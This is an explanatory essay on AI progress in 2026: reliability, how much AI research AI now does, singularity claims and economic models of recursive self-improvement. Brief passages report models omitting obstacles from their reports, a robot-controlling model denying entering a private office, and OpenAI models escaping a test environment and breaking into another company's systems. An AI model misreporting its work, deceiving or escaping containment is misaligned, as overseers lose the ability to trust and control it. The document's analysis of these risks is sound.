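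The models did much better when a separate neural network, already trained to walk, turned simple commands into joint movements. With this arrangement, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks. People don't consciously choose the force in each muscle either, so a language model with a ready-made controller is the fairer comparison with a person. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra directed a real humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. Using ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, the robot put away coffee bags and threw out old cartons. This shows that the combination can work outside a simulation, but not how often it fails.

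Across all the tests by Berman and colleagues except the navigation tasks, the average score rose steeply, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, out of a maximum of 1. Progress on individual tasks was less steady. Claude Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored 3% at getting round invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

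The parity claim is about intellectual work, so a machine can satisfy it without any physical skill. Physical skill affects the speed claim more, because people must build and run laboratories, power stations and chip factories until robots can.

### Reliability and candour over long tasks

Being able to do something is different from doing it dependably. A job with 40 steps, each done correctly 98% of the time, succeeds only 45% of the time if any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. A worker who caught and repaired half of the mistakes would raise this to 67%. On long jobs, catching and repairing mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them.

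In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, although two led its general index of AI capability. That standard is more demanding than a typical freelancer's and comes from one small research group. Still, the result fits the Remote Labor Index, on which the best model also fails more often than it succeeds.

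Progress on routine office work is slower than on puzzle games. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, compared with 60% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell by less than a quarter. On a separate test of long projects, Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's, but its presentation was worse.

Failures do much more harm when nobody reports them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent asked to add up a year's expenses from twelve monthly files might find only eleven. Someone can look for the missing file if the agent mentions it, but otherwise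 the wrong total may never be noticed.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could usually have reported the obstacle, and that training or instructions can change this behavior. People leave out bad news too, so testing a claim of parity would require comparing models with human workers given the same tasks with the same files missing.

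Models are less candid still when they control robots. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in a simulation. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In the simulation, they often misunderstood what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. These results show that a model's good answers about a situation are poor evidence that it will behave well in it. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen in a real home.

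### New ideas or more training

These gaps may exist because today's systems lack some ingredient, such as a way to keep learning after training, that no amount of further training will supply. Alternatively, they may be practical shortfalls that models will close as developers give them more computing power and more varied training.

The ARC Prize Foundation took something like the first view in March. It argued that AI reasoning works only where a model already knows the subject and can get exact feedback on its answers, and that talk of "jagged intelligence" obscures this dependence. It also wrote that human reasoning has no such limit. That goes too far, since an excellent chemist may be unable to make sense of a contract. But the foundation's explanation does fit the contrast between mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, and office work, which it usually can't.

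The history of the ARC tests supports both readings. For five years, larger models trained on more data made little progress on the first version. Progress came from a new idea, letting models reason at length before answering. Models then beat the third version within eight months, without any publicly known change as large as that one. Letting models keep their reasoning between moves helped a great deal, but it is closer to removing a handicap than to adding a new ability.

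A fourth version, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas. A low score at release would not be very informative if the designers, like those of Humanity's Last Exam, pick tasks that current models fail. The test would be more informative if they chose tasks by how people do on them, without checking any model first, and then tested several generations of models that had no training on anything similar. Steady gains across generations, with no change in the basic method, would favour the second reading.

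An evaluator could test lasting learning by giving a model the same kind of work for six months, letting it keep whatever notes it liked, and measuring each week how well it handled new cases and whether it could still handle the old kinds. A good human recruit would still be improving at the end. If each new model stopped improving after about the same number of weeks, however much training it had received beforehand, that would be strong evidence that models lack something more training doesn't provide. If each generation kept improving for longer than the last, more training would be closing the gap.

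## How much AI research AI now does, and whether the singularity has begun

Despite these gaps, several leaders of the AI industry declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same on social media. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". They mostly described faster progress, which is a weaker claim than Good's intelligence explosion.

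### What the leaders meant

Altman expects a gradual change. In a 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he argued that AI would keep gaining abilities and that each would come to seem routine. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that anything new that AI does can then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. This makes Altman's claim hard to refute. His claim also doesn't require progress to speed up.

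Musk had been making the claim since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In August he justified it by saying that "AI is already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it describes how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s and did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

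Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that most of the progress towards it is still to come. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". That term literally describes growth at a constant percentage rate, whereas in an explosion the rate itself rises.

Clark gave the fullest account in a lecture published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He also quoted Vinge's prediction that superhuman intelligence would create still more intelligent entities in ever less time, which is Good's mechanism. But most of his evidence was about AI's use in fields other than AI research, such as mathematics, drug design and laboratory robotics. AI could transform all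 of these without getting any better at designing AI.

In May, Clark had made a forecast closer to Good's idea. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028, people would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and have it do so entirely on its own. On that forecast, the singularity he announced in October could begin two years before AI can build its successors unaided.

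Altman spoke a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The industry analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this didn't prove a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. He thinks a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He is right that the break-in doesn't prove a singularity, because it is evidence about control, not the pace of progress. But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to have their own goals.

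One claim is that AI helps people do AI research. A second is that AI does some of the research itself while people supervise. A third, which Good's intelligence explosion requires, is that each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it.

Suppose two companies each take 12 months to build their first model. At the first company, AI then doubles the staff's speed once, so every later model takes six months. At the second, each model halves the time needed for the next, so the later ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The first company needs five and a half years to build ten models, and the second needs just under two. But after two models, both companies have taken 12 months and then six, so an outsider could not tell from their records which was having an intelligence explosion.

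### AI as a research assistant

The strongest public evidence that AI helps with AI research comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that appeared in June 2026. It includes these measurements:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
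| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who was about to go off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. If an engineer replaces a 50-line program with a 400-line program that does the same job, the amount of code rises eightfold with no gain in what the program does.

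In March, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the real figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of the extra code does useful work that people had put off. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of work on its most important projects.

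More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software either. If a team writes three times as much code as before but releases only 50% more programs, each release takes twice as much code. The programs may be larger or better, but nobody could tell that from the amount of code.

The gain is limited by the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half reading, planning and discussing results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much work. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Anthropic has met this problem, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

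The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, says in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He argues that matching everything people can do will take new ideas, not just better-optimised code.

That is a fair reading of the figures on code, but Marcus makes his case easier by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI is a useful coding tool. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and build its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet". Marcus is also reassured that AI can't do everything a person can, but an explosion would only require AI to excel at AI research. The essay also describes experiments in which Claude did more than write code.

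### AI as a researcher

In one of these experiments, Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average. Anthropic warns that this figure doesn't show how much faster the model could make the training of real models, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison with a person on the same task is more informative.

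In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

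The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this was research and not just coding. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could also see from the score whether each idea had worked. This kind of feedback, which proof checkers also provide, suits machines, but many research questions have no such score.

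Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the researcher or the AI had made the better choice. The share of cases in which it preferred the AI's choice rose from 51% to 64% within six months. This is encouraging for Anthropic, although 129 cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

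The 64% comes from moments Anthropic picked because the researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they are facing. If the two kinds were equally common, a model with those two success rates would beat the researcher about 42% of the time.

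### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The broadest measure of AI's role is an index that Anthropic published in September. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The index itself appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company calculated it:

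1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model graded the tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own.

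The scale comes from Epoch AI and resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At AL4, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, so in roughly two thirds of it AI took a substantial part without leading.

The rise is strikingly fast, but one Claude model gathered the evidence and another graded Claude's role. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own contribution, or to miss what people do away from their keyboards, none of these four steps would correct the error. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, which would help.

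Part of the 26% may also be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people kept doing 100 tasks and AI took on 35 more, AI would lead 26% of the total without having replaced anyone. It also matters which tasks AI leads, since deciding which model to train next affects the whole company, while finding out why a test failed may affect only an afternoon's work.

Anthropic's figures are probably not unique to it, since other companies report something similar, in less detail. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding or technical design, and to varying degrees to come up with research ideas.

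### The September warning

The paper Chan and colleagues published on 28 September drew attention mainly because of who signed it. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Chan and colleagues argue that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion.

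An explosion here means AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This is a more modest idea than progress that accelerates without limit, and it is easier to test. A company would qualify if it made as much progress in four months as it would in two years at today's pace, even if it then slowed down.

The argument relies heavily on how cheaply a company can copy software. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single company could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers on the computing power it already has. They also mention a tentative extrapolation in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that take people months.

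They cite evidence that AI has begun to do research of its own. In some situations, AI predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. That is an achievement, though workshops usually accept less complete work than the main conference does.

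The paper also describes weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems that do well on tests don't always make people more productive at work.

News reports led with the warning, but Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, also stresses that the signatories consider an explosion far from certain. According to their statement, the productivity gains from automating AI research have "not yet reached the threshold" for one, although newer systems are probably getting close. Clark signed the statement less than three weeks before he told the IMF meeting that the singularity was here. He presumably didn't think an explosion had started in between, which is further evidence that he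 meant something weaker by "singularity".

### What AI researchers expected

The September warning gives the views of people who agreed to sign it, so it can't show how opinion divides among researchers in general. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought a wider range of views by interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. These included seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities.

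Most of those they interviewed expected AI to take over research gradually, starting with code. Field and colleagues describe three stages:

- **Research speedup:** AI makes researchers faster, but people still direct and check everything.
- **Collaboration:** AI handles parts of a project on its own while people set the direction.
- **Full loop automation:** AI carries out complete research cycles without people.

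According to Anthropic's figures, the company was well into the collaboration stage a year later. Its agents had even completed a whole research cycle after people chose the question and the scoring rules.

Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience find it hard to pick out those few. Anthropic's experience fits this view. Its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing between them matters more than ever.

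Of the researchers interviewed, those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. The company researchers said they had watched confident objections turn out to be false. But several interviewees said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies gain from exaggerating what they can do. Academics face pressures too. One said that anyone at a university who raises the idea of an explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

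Each group therefore has reasons for its opinion that have little to do with evidence, and the number of researchers on each side shouldn't settle the question. Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 were also found through recommendations and professional connections. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

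They also took place before most of the results in Anthropic's essay, and some of the milestones that researchers named then are now much closer. Several researchers proposed watching for AI that could work on its own through a project that would take a person 40 hours. Systems at the time could manage one or two hours, and leading models have since far exceeded that.

### Whether each generation speeds up the next

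The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

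This is more important than the figures on code, because it measures how fast the models are improving rather than how busy the engineers are. A single doubling is what one would expect early in an explosion, but also what one would expect if AI had made researchers faster once and then stopped adding speed, as with the company whose models always take six months. If METR found in October 2027 that the pace had doubled again, the case for an explosion would be much stronger, unless Anthropic had simply bought far more computing power.

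Readers can't check the estimate themselves. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

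According to Anthropic's essay, the length of task that AI can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is another sign of acceleration. But growth is hyperbolic only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and a single drop could come from one improvement in method or from higher spending.

It is also unclear how much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers this estimate much too high and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Another group's model puts the figure at about eight times.

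According to Redwood Research, progress would have come close to doubling its pace if staff had really worked four times as fast in March, though Redwood doubts that they did. If Anthropic was right, AI's help in the spring can explain only a small part of the doubling that METR found in the autumn. Newer models may have helped much more, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong. Without knowing which, nobody can say how much more progress would speed up if AI became twice as useful again.

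If the singularity means a period when AI noticeably speeds up science, as Clark uses the term, it has probably begun, at least in mathematics. There is no public evidence that it has begun in Good's sense. AI helps with nearly all research and development at Anthropic and leads about a quarter of it, but people still supervise the work, choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, also treats the decisive step as something that hasn't happened, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

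If an intelligence explosion did begin, outsiders might not notice at first. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that nearly all the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends on what companies choose to publish. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep the AI systems that are best at research for internal use.

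OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a measurement that could help show whether the singularity has begun. Pachocki released OpenAI's record of "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of its training, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. A curve that fell more and more steeply would be a warning sign. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so the curve could look steady while AI was rapidly getting better at AI research.

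## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as a year ago doesn't show whether the pace will double again. AI adds to the effort put into AI research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing the two.

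### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing power needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, S doubled roughly every nine months. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving software. Then

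growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as good, the same effort improves it at half the percentage rate.

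Now suppose that AI supplies the effort, and that software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by the research group Forethought, also assumes that AI's research labour rises in proportion to software quality while the supply of chips stays constant. Under this assumption, E rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes c × S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows all three cases for software whose first doubling takes 12 months.

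| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | about 70 months |
| 0 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 42 months | about 242 months |

With λ − β at 0.2, the curve reaches infinity after about 93 months. Small differences in the exponents therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows for a long time, but the effect takes years to become visible. The first three doublings take 32, 36 and 42 months in total in the three cases. Bostrom's 18-month model amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 0, so a 10% improvement never gets harder to find.

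### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity in many fields by dividing each field's growth rate by the number of researchers who produced it. Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the 1970s. Because chip density grew at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell about eighteen-fold. In the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

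The eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion, the industry would have had far more than the 18-fold increase it needed. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is only 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy, assuming that λ is 1. Research productivity in chips fell so far because companies hired many more researchers and advanced the technology a very long way.

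Past growth also gives a quick test for AI software. If software S has grown at a steady rate while effort E rose, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of S. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio above 1 means that software would accelerate if it supplied its own researchers.

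The figures for chips and the economy in the table below follow from estimates by Bloom and colleagues. The others come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | λ/β, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.3 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
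| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | – |

The estimates for AI cluster around 1, where a clear forecast is hardest to make. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a range of 1 to 4, which is more favourable to acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.89 for language models, but they warn that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

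### Better researchers and more researchers

The standard equation treats effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Likewise, many copies of a mediocre AI might never do the work of a good one.

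Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI has more kinds of work to do but the same computing power to do it with.

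The efficiency figure in the table, 1.07, is only just above 1 because AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's test to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This puts the capability figure at 3.45, well above its threshold of 1, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

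Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the figure depends on which values the simulations allowed. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. AI companies could narrow that uncertainty by publishing better measurements.

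The central estimate is also fragile because it counts staff as the only research input, while laboratories have been buying computing power for experiments even faster than they have been hiring. If total effort has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same efficiency growth gives a ratio of 0.84, which implies that progress would slow down.

### How strong the loop is now

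Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help AI already gives is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

They then compare this threshold with past gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in March, which works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points, and even that is probably too high. To reach the threshold of 15% a point, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

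But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is also compatible with Tadepalli's, because Tadepalli asks what would happen as AI took over more of the research, rather than how much it helps today.

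Self-improvement could also speed up progress only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of the computing power for training and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. Some improvements also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to be strongest on tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably.

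*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews smaller experiments, in which systems criticise and revise their own work, and finds that most of these systems level off quickly. Self-Refine, a well-known method, stops helping after a few rounds, and without outside feedback a model's revisions can make its answers worse. A company that trains models can test them against proof checkers and real users, so it won't necessarily hit the same limit. Still, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues, much as Walsh does, that getting better at tasks doesn't always bring a better ability to produce improvements, which is the ability assumed to grow in E^λ.

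### Steps that nobody can hurry

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days go to a step that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, about a fivefold speedup. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take ten days, so a process can become at most ten times as fast when a tenth of it can't be sped up.

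This rules out infinite growth but allows very fast growth. In the worked example with λ − β at 0.2, suppose that every doubling includes 1.2 months of unavoidable waiting. The doubling time could then never fall below 1.2 months, which still allows almost ten doublings a year, or nearly a thousandfold improvement. Waiting would slow growth much more if each doubling needed more of it than the one before, for example because larger models take longer to test.

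Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard equation overlooks limits on how much research can be done in parallel. With a fixed λ, the equation implies that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the last.

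Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, and copies of one AI model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better tools for dividing up work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of agents, would help. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecast of an explosion is unaffected. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising. Trammell still expects automated research to lead to an explosion, but thinks nobody has measured enough to say when.

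### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If better planning can replace experiments, a fixed supply of chips need not limit their progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

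They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, computing power and researchers are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the company's research.

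In the growth equation, the condition for an explosion depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, software explodes when λ exceeds β, as before. If they are complements, it explodes only when β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

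They got two opposite estimates:

| What researchers need | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace computing power |
| Experiments close to the size of the best current models | −0.10 | Labour can't replace experiments |

The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates disagree because, relative to wages, computing power became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing power per researcher, which looks as if they were substituting it for staff. But the best models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to more staff, which looks as if research needs both.

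Neither estimate is strong, since both rest on just 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This weakens the estimate of −0.10 most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

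Software progress could speed up greatly even if labour and computing power are complements. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, the same formula allows only a doubling. Readers objected that the ratio of labour to computing power has already varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as evidence for a higher elasticity, but noted that it is less persuasive if progress depends mainly on large experiments.

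Whether self-improvement would speed up therefore depends largely on how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds if a laboratory can learn what it needs from models about as capable as last year's, but not if every test requires a model near the current frontier, because better algorithms also raise the frontier. An AI that became steadily better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones would remove much of the problem, and researchers could test that ability directly.

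### Feedback through the rest of the economy

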